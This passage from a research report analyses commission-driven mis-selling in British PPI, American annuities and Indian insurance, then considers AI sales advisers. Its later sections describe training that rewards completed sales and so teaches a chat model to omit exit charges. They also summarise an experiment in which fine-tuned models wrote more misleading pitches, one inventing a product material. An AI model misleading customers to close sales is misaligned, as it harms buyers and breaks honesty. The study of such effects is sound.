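The FSA's rules did not require anyone to tell the borrower about the commission. The regulator had considered the question in 2002 and decided that customers who knew the premium and the cover knew what they were buying. The court compared this to treating commission as a marketing cost, like advertising. The FSA also expected people to shop around for insurance, but the Competition Commission later found that PPI customers rarely did. In an earlier case over a policy with 87% commission, the Court of Appeal had ruled for the lender because the lender had broken no rule.

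The Supreme Court held that the earlier decision was wrong. Consumer credit law allows a court to reopen a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair, and a lender can be unfair without breaking a regulator's rule. Lord Sumption reasoned that Plevin must have known the broker was earning something, but that at some point a commission becomes so large that it is unfair not to tell the customer, and 71.8% was "a long way beyond it". Anyone who knew that more than two-thirds of the premium was going to intermediaries would have questioned whether the insurance was worth buying. Plevin lost her other argument against Paragon because the rules made the broker responsible for checking that the policy met her needs.

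The judges did not say how much undisclosed commission was unfair, so the regulator had to set a threshold. Under the FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints* (2017), firms had to presume unfairness if undisclosed commission and profit share exceeded 50% of what the customer had paid, and to refund the excess. For a policy like Plevin's, half the premium is £2,890 and the commission was £4,150, so the refund would be £1,260 before interest. Consumer groups thought the threshold was too high and the refund too small, while some firms thought the redress was too generous. The rule covered many ordinary sales, since sellers' income from personal-loan PPI averaged 75% of premiums between 2005 and 2009. A customer could now have a valid complaint even if the policy had suited them.

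### The bill

Firms paid £38.3 billion in redress between January 2011 and December 2019, according to the FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*. That is more than three times the £11.8 billion reported for personal pensions, without adjusting for inflation. The full cost is higher. The FCA stopped updating the figure during the pandemic, while firms were still working through complaints made before the deadline of 29 August 2019. For most of the period, the total also excludes smaller firms, which accounted for about 5% of complaints.

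The number of people who received this money is less certain, because the official figures count policies and complaints rather than people. Firms had handled 18.4 million complaints by early 2017. Some customers had several policies, and a significant share of complaints came from people who had never had PPI.

It would also be wrong to treat all 45 million policies as mis-sold. By 2017 firms were upholding about 80% of complaints from people who had held a policy, but dissatisfied customers are more likely to complain. The FCA pointed out that many other policyholders had claimed successfully on their insurance.

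The banks resisted paying compensation for some time. In 2009 the ombudsman was upholding up to 89% of PPI complaints, which strongly suggests that many sales shared a fault. When the FSA set standards for handling complaints in 2010, the banks' trade association went to court, arguing that the regulator was applying the standards retrospectively. The association lost in April 2011.

This delay created an opportunity for claims management companies, which pursue compensation for a share of the proceeds. Citizens Advice's survey *The cost of redress* found that 39% of the companies' users had not known they could claim by themselves. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) estimated that these companies received between £3.8 billion and £5 billion (17% to 23%) of the £22.2 billion in compensation that firms paid between April 2011 and November 2015. Customers could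 have had the same service free from the ombudsman.

### A profit the regulator missed

The FSA had fined PPI sellers repeatedly since 2005, but Martin Wheatley, who ran its supervision of firms' conduct, admitted in *City regulator* (Anker, 2012) that "we never learned just how profitable it was for banks." He thought the FSA had concentrated too much on whether firms complied with its rules, and he promised that its successor would look at where companies made their money.

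The Competition Commission had worked out the profits from premiums, commission, claims and the number of policies, all of which the sellers could supply. High profits, very low claims and customers who hardly ever compared prices should together have prompted someone to ask what buyers of PPI were getting for their money. High profits alone would not have proved mis-selling, since a firm can earn them from a good product or an efficient sales team.

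It would also have shown the FSA how little its penalties mattered. The largest PPI fine it imposed between 2005 and 2010 was £7 million, on Alliance & Leicester, and most were far smaller. Wheatley gave £100,000 as an example of a fine that meant nothing beside the profits. A lender making £540 per policy (£640 of income less £100 of costs) could earn back that fine by selling about 185 more policies.

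## What do American annuity sales show about commission and a duty to the client?

Commission was so common in the British cases that it is hard to say how the same sellers would have behaved without it. American annuities allow a closer test because insurers publish the commission they pay on one type of annuity and a seller's legal duty to the client depends partly on the state.

### What the buyer gets and what the seller earns

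Most annuities sold in the United States serve more as savings products than as pensions. The buyer pays a premium, leaves it to grow for years, and then takes an income or a lump sum. A fixed annuity grows at a set rate. A fixed indexed annuity follows a share index, such as the S&P 500, between a floor and a cap. If the floor is zero and the cap is 6%, the buyer earns 6% in a year when the index rises 20% and nothing in a year when it falls 20%. The buyer of a variable annuity chooses among investment funds and bears any losses, but can pay extra for guarantees.

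Buyers who withdraw their money early usually pay a surrender charge, which shrinks over time and disappears within about ten years. Variable annuities also carry yearly charges. On an indexed annuity, the insurer mostly earns the difference between the index's return and the amount the insurer credits to the buyer.

The insurer pays the seller a percentage of the premium. Buyers rarely see this as a deduction, because the insurer recovers it gradually from charges. If they leave early, a surrender charge protects the insurer. One insurer let sellers choose between 6.5% at the time of sale and 2% followed by 0.75% of the account's value each year. On a steady $100,000 account, the first option pays $6,500 immediately, and the second takes until the seventh year to reach that total.

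A seller who has taken the upfront commission can earn another by persuading the client to switch. In May 2016 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, fined MetLife Securities $20 million over such switches and ordered it to pay customers $5 million. The firm had approved about 35,500 applications to replace one variable annuity with another between 2009 and 2014. FINRA concluded from a random sample that 72% of the applications had misstated or omitted an important fact about the costs or guarantees of the annuity the customer already owned. Some customers were told that their old annuity was more expensive than the new one when it was cheaper. FINRA called the errors negligent, so the case does not prove that anyone lied to earn commission. But the firm earned at least $152 million in commission from replacements over those six years, about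 six times the fine and compensation combined.

### Separating the broker's interest from the buyer's

In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2020) measured how strongly commission affects sales. They collected quarterly sales, charges and features for 2,199 variable annuities from 98 insurers between 2005 and mid-2020. They copied the commissions by hand from the prospectuses insurers must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal investment regulator. Upfront commission averaged 6% of the premium and ranged from zero to over 10%.

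A sales figure alone cannot show whose interest prevailed, because the broker and the buyer both have a say in the purchase. The study's solution starts from what each of them cares about. A buyer who knows an annuity's charges, funds and guarantees has no reason to care how the insurer and the broker divide the proceeds. So if two annuities are alike in those respects and the one with the higher commission sells better, the broker's interest is the likely reason. In simplified form, the study estimates

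log(sales) = α × yearly charges + γ × commission + effect of other features

Sales were roughly 42% higher when yearly charges were one percentage point lower (α ≈ −0.42), and roughly 18% higher when commission was one point higher (γ ≈ 0.18).

Sales are almost four times as sensitive to the broker's interest as to the buyer's when both are measured as a share of the investment. The figures above seem to give the buyer's interest more weight because the buyer pays the charge every year, while the broker receives the upfront commission once. Over 15 years, at a discount rate of 8%, one point of yearly charges is worth 8.56% of the investment. Saving the buyer 1% of the investment therefore raises sales by 0.42 / 8.56, or 4.9%, while giving the broker an extra 1% raises them by 18%.

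The ratio depends on how long the buyer keeps the annuity. With the same estimates and discount rate, it falls to about 2.2 if the buyer keeps the annuity for seven years. The two interests would carry equal weight only if buyers gave up their annuities within three years, when many would have to pay a surrender charge.

An annuity with a high commission might also have some attraction that the data do not record. To reduce this problem, Egan and colleagues compared different versions of the same annuity. In 2012, for example, Prudential sold one annuity in two versions with the same 59 funds. The first paid the broker 5.5% and locked the buyer in for four years. The second paid the broker 2%, had no lock-in and cost the buyer 0.05 percentage points more a year. In the last quarter of that year, sales were $3.18 billion for the first version and $240 million for the second. Some buyers may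 have preferred the slightly lower charge. But across 261 such comparisons, after adjustment for charges and long lock-ins, each extra percentage point of commission was still associated with about 14% more sales.

Insurers may also set commissions according to how well they expect an annuity to sell. To account for this, the study isolated the part of each commission that could be predicted from the commissions the insurer paid on ordinary life insurance before it launched the annuity. Those earlier commissions should not affect how much buyers want the annuity. The estimated effect of commission was larger with this method.

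Commission could harm buyers because, on average, worse annuities paid more of it. Each extra percentage point of yearly charges came with 1.9 points more commission, or 0.7 points after allowing for the annuity's other features. Annuities with fewer and worse-performing funds also tended to pay higher commission.

### The 2016 rule

In early 2015, American brokers selling annuities had to recommend something suitable but did not owe a fiduciary duty under federal law. That February, President Obama announced a plan to change this for retirement savings. The Department of Labor, which oversees workplace retirement plans, issued the rule in April 2016. It required advisers to act in the client's best interest and accept no more than reasonable pay. Firms could still pay commission if they accepted the fiduciary duty, disclosed their conflicts of interest and adopted policies to limit them.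 Clients could enforce the duty through class actions.

Firms reacted before the rule was final. Egan and colleagues found that sales of the most expensive quarter of variable annuities fell by 52% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, while sales of the cheapest quarter fell by 9%. In a Deloitte survey published in March 2016, 78% of brokerages and similar firms were already planning or making changes. From 2016, sales were about twice as sensitive to charges as before.

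Selling expensive annuities had become a legal risk, but among annuities with the same charges and features, brokers still sold more of those that paid them higher commission. Insurers also reacted by closing expensive annuities to new buyers and launching cheaper ones, so part of the improvement happened before a broker met a client.

Egan and colleagues estimate that the changes raised buyers' returns, adjusted for risk, by up to 0.3 percentage points a year. Combined sales of variable and indexed annuities fell by 5%. The people who no longer bought would have had to lose 5.7 percentage points a year to cancel out the gain.

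The rule applied to the whole country at once, which weakens this evidence. Average charges fell sharply in 2016 and 2017, but by early 2020 they were back on their earlier downward trend. The rule may have brought forward a change that was already under way.

### Brokers on either side of a state border

State courts have created a more useful comparison, because only some have ruled that brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty under judge-made common law. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2020) studied 22,472 annuity contracts sold between 2013 and 2015 by an unnamed company, one of the five largest in the annuity market. All the contracts came from counties on the border between a state with this duty and a state without it.

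Buyers on one side of a border might still differ from those on the other. The study therefore used a second group of sellers, registered investment advisers, who sell the same annuities but owe a federal fiduciary duty in every state. A difference in local buyers should affect both groups, while a difference in brokers' duties should mainly affect brokers. The estimate is

effect of the duty = difference for brokers across the border − difference for investment advisers across the border

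In states with the duty, brokers sold annuities whose risk-adjusted returns were 0.20 percentage points a year higher than in states without it. For investment advisers, returns were 0.06 points lower. The gain in returns on broker-sold annuities, relative to adviser-sold ones, was therefore about 0.25 points a year on an average return of 2.8%. That is about $300 a year on the average broker-sold contract of $119,400. The statistical uncertainty is considerable, and a true effect anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.47 points would fit the data.

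These returns are also calculations of what each annuity could earn if the buyer chose funds, timed withdrawals and used guarantees as well as possible. Real buyers will often do worse. The study shows that brokers under the duty sold annuities with better prospects, but it did not measure what buyers earned.

Counties with the duty had 16% fewer brokerage firms, but sales of variable annuities from all insurers showed no clear change there, and the estimate makes a fall of more than about 10% unlikely. The number and total value of contracts sold by the company in the study showed no clear change either.

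Fewer firms could mean that the duty merely raised overheads, which happened to drive out bad advisers. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this by looking at the whole range of annuities sold as well as the average. Higher overheads alone would make some firms leave without bringing in new kinds of adviser, whereas making bad advice more costly to give could also make it worthwhile for firms offering especially good advice to enter. They found evidence that the duty had made bad advice more costly. In the published version, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) conclude that both effects were at work, and their simulations suggest that a stricter duty would improve advice further.

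### Safer for the buyer or for the seller?

The duty made an annuity sold by a broker 11 percentage points less likely to be variable, as brokers switched to fixed indexed annuities. In an earlier draft, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) note that neither type is better for every buyer, so the switch alone does not prove that buyers were better off. A saver who has 30 years left to invest and can tolerate losses might reasonably want a variable annuity, because it offers funds with no cap on gains.

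By the study's calculations, indexed annuities tended to offer better risk-adjusted returns, which is a good reason for a broker with a fiduciary duty to prefer them. They are also easier to explain, and the buyer cannot lose money when the market falls, so fewer clients are likely to complain. It is unclear from the data whether brokers were looking after their clients or protecting themselves from lawsuits. Brokers also gave up little commission by switching from variable to indexed annuities. In 2016 the average commission was 5.5% on indexed annuities and 6.36% on variable ones, a difference of $860 on a $100,000 sale.

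The evidence is clearer within variable annuities, because the choice between annuity types doesn't affect the comparison. Brokers under the duty sold products that had about 12% more funds with high ratings and better past returns after fund charges. Average fund charges were slightly higher, so these brokers were not simply choosing the cheapest annuity.

### The industry's objections

In *Flawed Study Captures the Variable Annuity Industry’s Attention* (2020), Sheryl Moore, who runs market research firms for the annuity industry, criticized an early draft of the study by Egan and colleagues. She objected that a prospectus states the highest commission an insurer might pay, and that insurers rarely pay that much. The study's commission figures went up to 16%, but she knew of no variable annuity that paid more than 8%.

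Egan and colleagues checked the selling agreements for some annuities and found the same commission rates as in the prospectuses. Random errors in the commission figures would normally make the link with sales look weaker than it is. Moore described a possible systematic error, which would be more serious. An insurer's own brokers get an office, staff and benefits from their employer, while independent brokers must pay for these out of their commission, which they also share with their firm. But Egan and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and found no clear difference in the effect of commission.

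Moore is right that the published commission goes to the brokerage, which decides how much to pass on to the salesperson. The study therefore measures the combined financial interest of the firm and the salesperson. This is more relevant to a commercially tuned AI adviser than the salesperson's share alone, because the AI's owner has no salesperson to share the revenue with.

She also blamed the fall in sales on the disruption caused by insurers overhauling their systems to comply with the 2016 rule. Disruption could explain a general fall, but sales of expensive annuities fell by 52% and sales of cheap ones by 9%, so it would have had to affect the expensive ones much more. Moore adds that brokerages withdrew many variable annuities they considered unsuitable, which is close to what the rule was meant to achieve.

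Her argument about small savers is harder to dismiss. She says most advisers with a fiduciary duty refuse clients with less than about $250,000, while the average annuity sale is under $200,000. Commission makes small clients worth serving because the adviser earns more up front. A 6% commission on a $50,000 annuity pays $3,000 at once, and an adviser charging 1% a year would need six years to earn as much.

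If the duty had made brokers drop small savers, the average contract should have grown in states that imposed it. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant change in contract size. Egan and colleagues compared annuities by minimum investment and found no sign that sales of those open to small savers fell relative to the rest after 2015, though they had no data on buyers' wealth. Commission remained legal under the duty in both studies, so neither can show what would happen to small savers if regulators banned it.

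The industry's claim that fiduciary rules reduce access to advice extends beyond annuities. AltsWire reports that opponents of such rules cited a 2017 Deloitte study of the 2016 rule's effect on more than 10 million small retirement accounts. Annuity sales do not show whether people with other investments lost that access.

### The law since 2018

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 2016 rule in March 2018, ruling that the Department of Labor had exceeded its authority. Sales did not become less sensitive to charges over the next two years. Firms may have kept their new practices partly because several states were planning their own rules. In 2018, Massachusetts brought a case accusing a firm of ignoring the policies it had adopted to comply with the federal rule.

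In June 2019 the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, which forbids brokers from putting their own interests ahead of the client's. Lawyers and regulators still disagree about how far it falls short of a fiduciary duty.

The Department of Labor tried again in 2024 with a narrower rule. It would have covered one-off recommendations about retirement savings, including annuity purchases, according to 401(k) Specialist's *DOL Lets Biden-Era Fiduciary Rule Die in Court*. It would also have applied when someone moved money out of a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. Life insurers' trade groups sued, and two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule before it took effect. The department appealed, but under a new administration it asked to drop the case, and the Fifth Circuit agreed in November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Labor Department’s 401(k) Rule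 Case* (2025) reported. Both Texas courts had struck the rule down by 17 March 2026, according to Mealey's *With DOL Dropping Opposition, 2024 ERISA Fiduciary Rule Is Vacated* (2026).

Regulation Best Interest and the states' own best-interest standards remain in force (InvestmentNews, *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups*, 2026). The state standards matter most for fixed and indexed annuities, which are usually insurance products outside the SEC's rules. Most states base theirs on a model regulation from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state insurance regulators' joint body, which revised it in 2020. It requires sellers to act in the buyer's best interest, without putting their own financial interest first, and to record the reasons for each recommendation. Insurers must end sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward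 sales of particular annuities within a limited period.

The model regulation does not make the seller a fiduciary, and its definition of a material conflict of interest excludes commission. The seller must disclose what kinds of payment they receive, but has to estimate the amount only if the buyer asks. British pension sellers worked under a similar rule in 1988.

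## Were incentives the cause, and would the same cause act on a machine?

Pensions, loan insurance and annuities have little in common as products, but their sellers worked under similar conditions.

| | British personal pensions | British PPI | American annuities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who earned money from the sale | Insurers' salespeople and independent advisers | Lenders and their sales staff | Brokerages and their brokers |
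| What earned it | Selling a pension, but not advising a client to stay in an employer's scheme | Adding a policy to a loan, and sometimes reaching a monthly target | Selling an annuity, or replacing an old one |
| When the harm showed | Often at retirement, decades later | When the insurer rejected a claim, or never | Over years of charges, or on early withdrawal |
| What the customer could check | The employer's scheme, if they knew to ask; little about commission before 1995 | The premium, but not the commission | For variable annuities, the charges and the maximum commission |
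| Who noticed first | Critics, before the launch | Journalists, then the insurance ombudsman | Unclear; FINRA established the facts at MetLife |

In both British cases, warnings came long before the regulators acted. *Regulatory Lessons from the Payment Protection Insurance Mis-selling Scandal in the UK* (Ferran, 2012) cites a Guardian article headlined "Protection Racket" from January 1989, sixteen years before the FSA took over regulating PPI sales. The official competition inquiry began only after Citizens Advice made a formal complaint.

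The table can't prove that pay caused the harm, because it includes only cases that went wrong. The annuity studies are better evidence, since they found that brokers sold more of the same annuity when it paid them a higher commission. But whether anything similar could happen to software depends on how commission changed the advice, which the studies don't show.

### When commission outweighs the client

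Suppose an adviser recommends whichever product has the higher

score = value to the client + λ × commission

λ (lambda) is the weight an adviser gives to their own earnings. At λ = 0 they ignore commission, and at λ = 1 they value a pound of commission as much as a pound of the client's money.

Product A is worth £1,000 to the client and pays the adviser £50. Product B is worth £900 and pays £300. The adviser scores A at 1,000 + 50λ and B at 900 + 300λ, and so switches to B once

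λ > (1,000 − 900) / (300 − 50) = 0.4

This adviser doesn't have to be a crook to recommend B. At λ = 0.5 they care twice as much about the client's money as about their own, but the extra £250 B earns them still outweighs the £100 it costs the client.

The same calculation gives a less believable answer for British pensions. The worker in the earlier example gave up employer contributions worth about £18,700 at the date of the sale, while the seller earned at most £2,250. A seller who knew this would have needed a λ above 8 to recommend leaving the scheme. Some salesmen may have cared that little about their clients, but it seems more likely that many did not know what their clients were losing. The model can allow for this if "value to the client" means the adviser's estimate of that value. An adviser who wrongly thinks B is worth £1,050 will recommend it even at λ = 0.

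Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, analyse an adviser who is unsure which product suits the client. The adviser puts the probability that A is the better match at *q*. They also gain an amount *w* if the client buys the right product, because they have a conscience, want to keep their licence or fear a fine. They recommend A if

*q* ≥ 1/2 − (commission on A − commission on B) / 2*w*

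A high *w* has the same effect as a low λ. If B pays £250 more and *w* is £500, the adviser recommends B unless they are at least 75% sure A is better. If *w* is below £250, they recommend B even when certain A is better.

Only the difference between the two commissions matters in this formula. When two firms are equally efficient, the model predicts that they will pay equal commission and that advice will be unbiased, however high the commission is. This may explain why commission did so much damage in Britain, where the alternative to a personal pension was often an employer's scheme that paid the seller nothing, and the alternative to PPI was usually no insurance at all.

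Volume bonuses can bias advice even between identical firms. In Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani's *When Liability is Not Enough* (2022), an adviser sees two customers and earns a bonus for selling both of them the same firm's product. Suppose *w*, the adviser's loss from an unsuitable sale, is £500, the bonus is £200 and the ordinary commissions are equal. An adviser who has sold A to the first customer will recommend it to the second even if there is only a 30% chance that A is the better match. The second customer's advice therefore depends on what the first customer bought, just as the advice given to a PPI seller's 40th customer of the month depended on earlier sales. Making advisers more liable for unsuitable sales does not help in this model, because firms respond with a bigger bonus that restores the bias.

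### Insurance agents in India

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) tested the advice of life insurance agents in India by sending them mystery shoppers. A handful of shoppers made 823 visits in two cities, according to the research organisation IFMR LEAD.

The agents could recommend term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, or whole-life insurance, which includes a savings plan. Whole life was the worse choice for anyone able to save elsewhere. One leading policy with a savings plan cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, while term insurance with the same initial cover cost 2,767 rupees a year. By the study's calculation, a customer who bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates would have 50% more money after 25 years than with the first policy.

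When shoppers said they wanted affordable cover in case they died early, only 5% of agents recommended term insurance alone, while 74% recommended whole life alone. Agents had a strong financial reason to recommend whole life. At one insurer, first-year commission could reach 35% of the premium on whole-life policies and 25% on term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn 8,815 rupees on the whole-life policy described above and 692 rupees on the term policy, although both came from a different insurer.

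All the agents worked on commission, so the study could not compare them with agents on salary. But a rule that took effect in July 2010 provided another test by requiring agents to disclose their commission on one type of investment-linked policy. Agents became much less likely to recommend that policy and switched to whole-life policies, which paid higher commission that they did not have to disclose. Ignorance alone can't explain the switch, because the rule didn't change what agents knew about insurance.

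Agents also told customers what they wanted to hear. They were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if the shopper needed it, and 10 points more likely if the shopper had merely heard that it was good. They went along with mistaken preferences even when the suitable policy would have paid them more. Contradicting a customer may lose the sale, and the commission with it. In the simple λ model, the client always follows the advice, so this risk is absent. A chat model could learn to do the same as the agents if its training rewarded completed sales.

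Some agents seem to have known very little. One said that term insurance was "not for women", and another offered a whole-life policy while calling it term insurance. In the published version, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) concluded from a follow-up survey that both agents' limited knowledge and their commission contributed to the poor advice.

### Advisers who took their own advice

Looking at how advisers invest their own money is one way to tell greed from error. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) studied 3,276 Canadian advisers and their 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers sold investment funds on commission and owed their clients no fiduciary duty.

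The advisers made much the same choices with their own money as their clients did. Both groups invested almost entirely in funds whose managers try to beat the market, rather than in cheaper index funds. The advisers' funds charged an average of 2.43% a year and the clients' funds 2.36%. After adjustment for risk, fees and the commission advisers earned on their own purchases, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have by tracking the market.

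The study followed more than 400 advisers after they left the industry, when they no longer had a reason to buy expensive funds just to persuade clients to do the same. They still preferred actively managed funds, and the funds they bought were as expensive as before compared with others of the same type. Advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year if they had copied their clients' portfolios exactly, which makes it unlikely that they knew better and kept the good investments for themselves.

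The advisers' employers do not seem to have taught them these habits either. Some had been clients before they became advisers, and had already invested in much the same way.

This evidence has limits. An honest person can easily believe that a skilled manager will beat the market, but less easily that a self-employed borrower needs insurance that excludes the self-employed. An earlier version of the study, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), also found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. And commission may bias advice even after it stops, as it did in an experiment described in Chen's *Removing commissions does not restore impartial advice* (2017).

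There is better evidence that rewards for selling shaped which products people bought than that most sellers knowingly put commission ahead of their clients.

### Selection without intent

A firm can profit from its advisers' honest mistakes. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that firms with poor incentives may hire people who give "sincere, but expensive, advice". They do not think this happened at the two firms they studied, where the advisers were independent franchisees and the firms checked little about them beyond their licences.

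Advisers with more clients were more likely to stay in business. Each year about 99% of those with more than 100 clients did, compared with 81% of those with five or fewer. Advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their colleagues, so competition was not driving them out.

A firm that promotes its best sellers and copies their pitch can speed this up. Suppose one in ten of its sellers sincerely believes in product B, and each believer sells 50% more than each of the others. Every seller has a λ of zero. After each round of hiring and training, the firm adjusts its sales force so that each group's share of staff matches its share of the last round's sales. The ratio of believers to others rises by 50% each round, so believers make up 46% of the sales force after five rounds and 86% after ten. Nobody has lied for money, and the managers may never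 have asked whether product A was better for the client.

Training can do the same to a chat model. If answers that promote B lead to more sales and training rewards sales, the model will promote B more often. It doesn't have to want money or understand that B is worse.

The developer might instead score answers by adding the client's benefit to the firm's revenue, with a weight of λ on revenue. With the products above, training would favour B once λ passed 0.4. Someone at the firm would at least have had to choose λ. If the score counts only completed sales, the client's benefit matters only when it helps to close a sale, and the firm can train the adviser this way without anyone deciding how much that benefit should count.

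### What changes when the seller is a model

Firms pay commission partly to motivate salespeople, and a chat model doesn't need that motivation. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) argues that mis-selling arises because firms ask the same people to find customers and to advise them. Finding customers takes effort, so the firm pays for sales, which tempts the agent to recommend the product to everyone. A chatbot responds to any customer who opens the app, however little the firm earns from the conversation. A firm that wants to give good advice can therefore stop rewarding sales without its adviser doing less work.

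However, steering customers costs a firm less when the adviser is unpaid. To win over a human adviser with a λ of 0.4, the seller of B has to pay over £250 more than the seller of A, and the extra payment rises the more the adviser cares about the client. A firm with its own chatbot can change the system prompt or the reward signal and pay nothing extra per sale. The original developer may have trained the model to resist such instructions, but the model in the fund experiment promoted the worse fund when instructed to in its prompt.

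Copies of the same model also behave much more alike than human advisers do. Greubel and colleagues found that their chatbot's language varied less than that of the human advisers. Suppose a firm employs 100 advisers, each with an independent 5% chance of giving bad advice. About five will probably give bad advice. If the firm replaces them all with one model that has a 5% chance of giving bad advice, the expected harm is the same, but there is a 5% chance that every customer gets bad advice. The example exaggerates the difference, because salespeople with the same training and commission tend to make the same mistakes.

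Uniformity can also make second opinions less useful. Some of the Indian shoppers needed term insurance but leaned towards whole life. Anagol and colleagues found that agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations if one of these shoppers mentioned having spoken to another agent. But a customer who consults two chatbots may be consulting the same underlying model twice. Uniformity does make testing easier. A firm can test one copy on thousands of invented customers and learn a good deal about how the other copies will behave, provided they use the same prompt and product data.

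A change to the model or its prompt can reach every customer at once. Bank of America's Erica handled more than three billion interactions between 2018 and August 2025, according to Greubel and colleagues. That averages over a million a day, though most were probably not about choosing a product. MetLife approved about 35,500 annuity replacements in six years. A faulty update to a popular chatbot could affect that many people before anyone had reason to complain.

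The firm can correct the fault just as quickly, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of salespeople. But it has to find the fault first. Pension customers may not discover the harm for decades, so a firm that waits for complaints gains little from being able to correct the fault quickly. A new prompt also doesn't help people who have already bought the product. Fast updates therefore lower the risk if the firm tests its chatbot thoroughly, but raise it otherwise.

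Firms can store a chatbot's conversations and replay them. Regulators checking old pension sales had to rely on files that often lacked evidence of proper advice. A saved chat would show both the firm and a supervisor what the customer said and what advice they received.

A firm can also replay a chatbot's conversation with one detail changed, which it can't do with a salesman. Suppose the chatbot recommends product B when its prompt gives the firm's commission as £300. If the firm cuts the commission to £50 in the prompt, reruns the conversation many times, and the chatbot usually recommends A, the commission was influencing the advice. Egan and colleagues needed data on 2,199 annuities to separate the seller's interest from the buyer's.

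This test can miss a bias that came from training. A model that has learned to favour B may recommend it whatever commission the prompt mentions. To detect that, the firm would have to keep the versions of the model from before and after training and compare their answers.

Stored conversations can also make mis-selling worse. They show which explanations, reassurances and omissions came before a purchase, and the firm can use them to train the next version to sell more.

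## How can a sales incentive enter an AI adviser during training?

The simplest way to train a chatbot on its stored conversations is to keep the ones that ended in a sale and train the next version to imitate them. Transcripts of a human sales team's best calls would work equally well.

Training of this kind adjusts the model to make each successful reply more likely. It does so by reducing a quantity known as the loss:

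loss = −average of log(probability that the model produces the successful reply)

If the model assigns a reply a probability of 0.2, the loss for that reply is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on this probability, not on whether the reply is true or what it leaves out.

### Ten rounds of copying

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a savings plan in two styles, which it uses equally often. The honest style mentions the plan's exit charge and leads to a sale in 10% of chats. The other omits the charge and leads to a sale in 13%. After 1,000 chats in each style, the firm has 100 successful chats that mention the charge and 130 that omit it. A model that copies this mix of successful chats will omit the charge 57% of the time.

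Each further round multiplies the odds of omission by 13/10:

odds of omission after *n* rounds = starting odds × 1.3ⁿ

After ten rounds the odds are 13.8 to 1, so the chatbot omits the charge in about 93% of chats. The share of chats that end in a sale has risen only from 11.5% to 12.8%, which a manager could easily attribute to better explanations. Even if the chatbot had started by omitting the charge in just 1% of chats, it would omit it in most chats after 18 rounds. This can happen without anyone intending it, as with the sales force that filled up with sincere believers in product B.

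The example assumes that the model copies the mixture exactly and that customers never catch on. Real training is messier, and copying one habit can also affect other behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes experiments that trained models on examples containing errors and then tested their general honesty. Subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones. The paper also warns that a model can become less honest when its developer trains it on conversations that biased users favoured, even if nobody put anything malicious in the data. A firm that removes outright lies from its sales transcripts may therefore still train a less honest model.

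### Simulated shoppers

El and Zou (2025) tried this kind of copying in *Moloch's Bargain* on two small models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each has about eight billion adjustable numbers. The models read Amazon descriptions of electronic goods and wrote one-paragraph sales pitches. Their instructions were to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

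For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two pitches and 20 simulated shoppers chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the shoppers, using character sketches such as that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, used the loss above and trained the model on the pitch that most shoppers preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what each shopper thought of the pitches:

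loss = loss on the winning pitch + loss on the shoppers' comments

El and Zou then tested the models on another 1,024 products and had a larger model, GPT-4o, look for misrepresentation.

| Model and training method | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
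| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

A draw would be 50%. The shoppers had to buy one of the two products, so the contests measure which pitch they preferred, not whether more people bought.

The increases in misleading pitches are small in absolute terms. Llama's rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand pitches. Qwen's rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or about five more per thousand, although that version sold hardly any better than before. The paper's abstract makes the effect sound stronger by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales became 5.7% more likely to mislead, and the one that became 14.0% more likely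 to mislead gained 5.9 points.

GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and the individual results further weaken the Llama finding. It found misrepresentation in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, and in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after training with comments. Most of the apparent rise therefore depends on the single low reading of 1.76%. The Qwen result is more consistent, since every check after training on winning pitches found a higher rate than every check before it.

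The clearest evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the shoppers were described only by age, sex, income, education and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. After training with comments, Llama won 57% of contests, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. The results of all three checks were higher than before.

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training with comments, the model's pitch advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which appeared nowhere in the product description.

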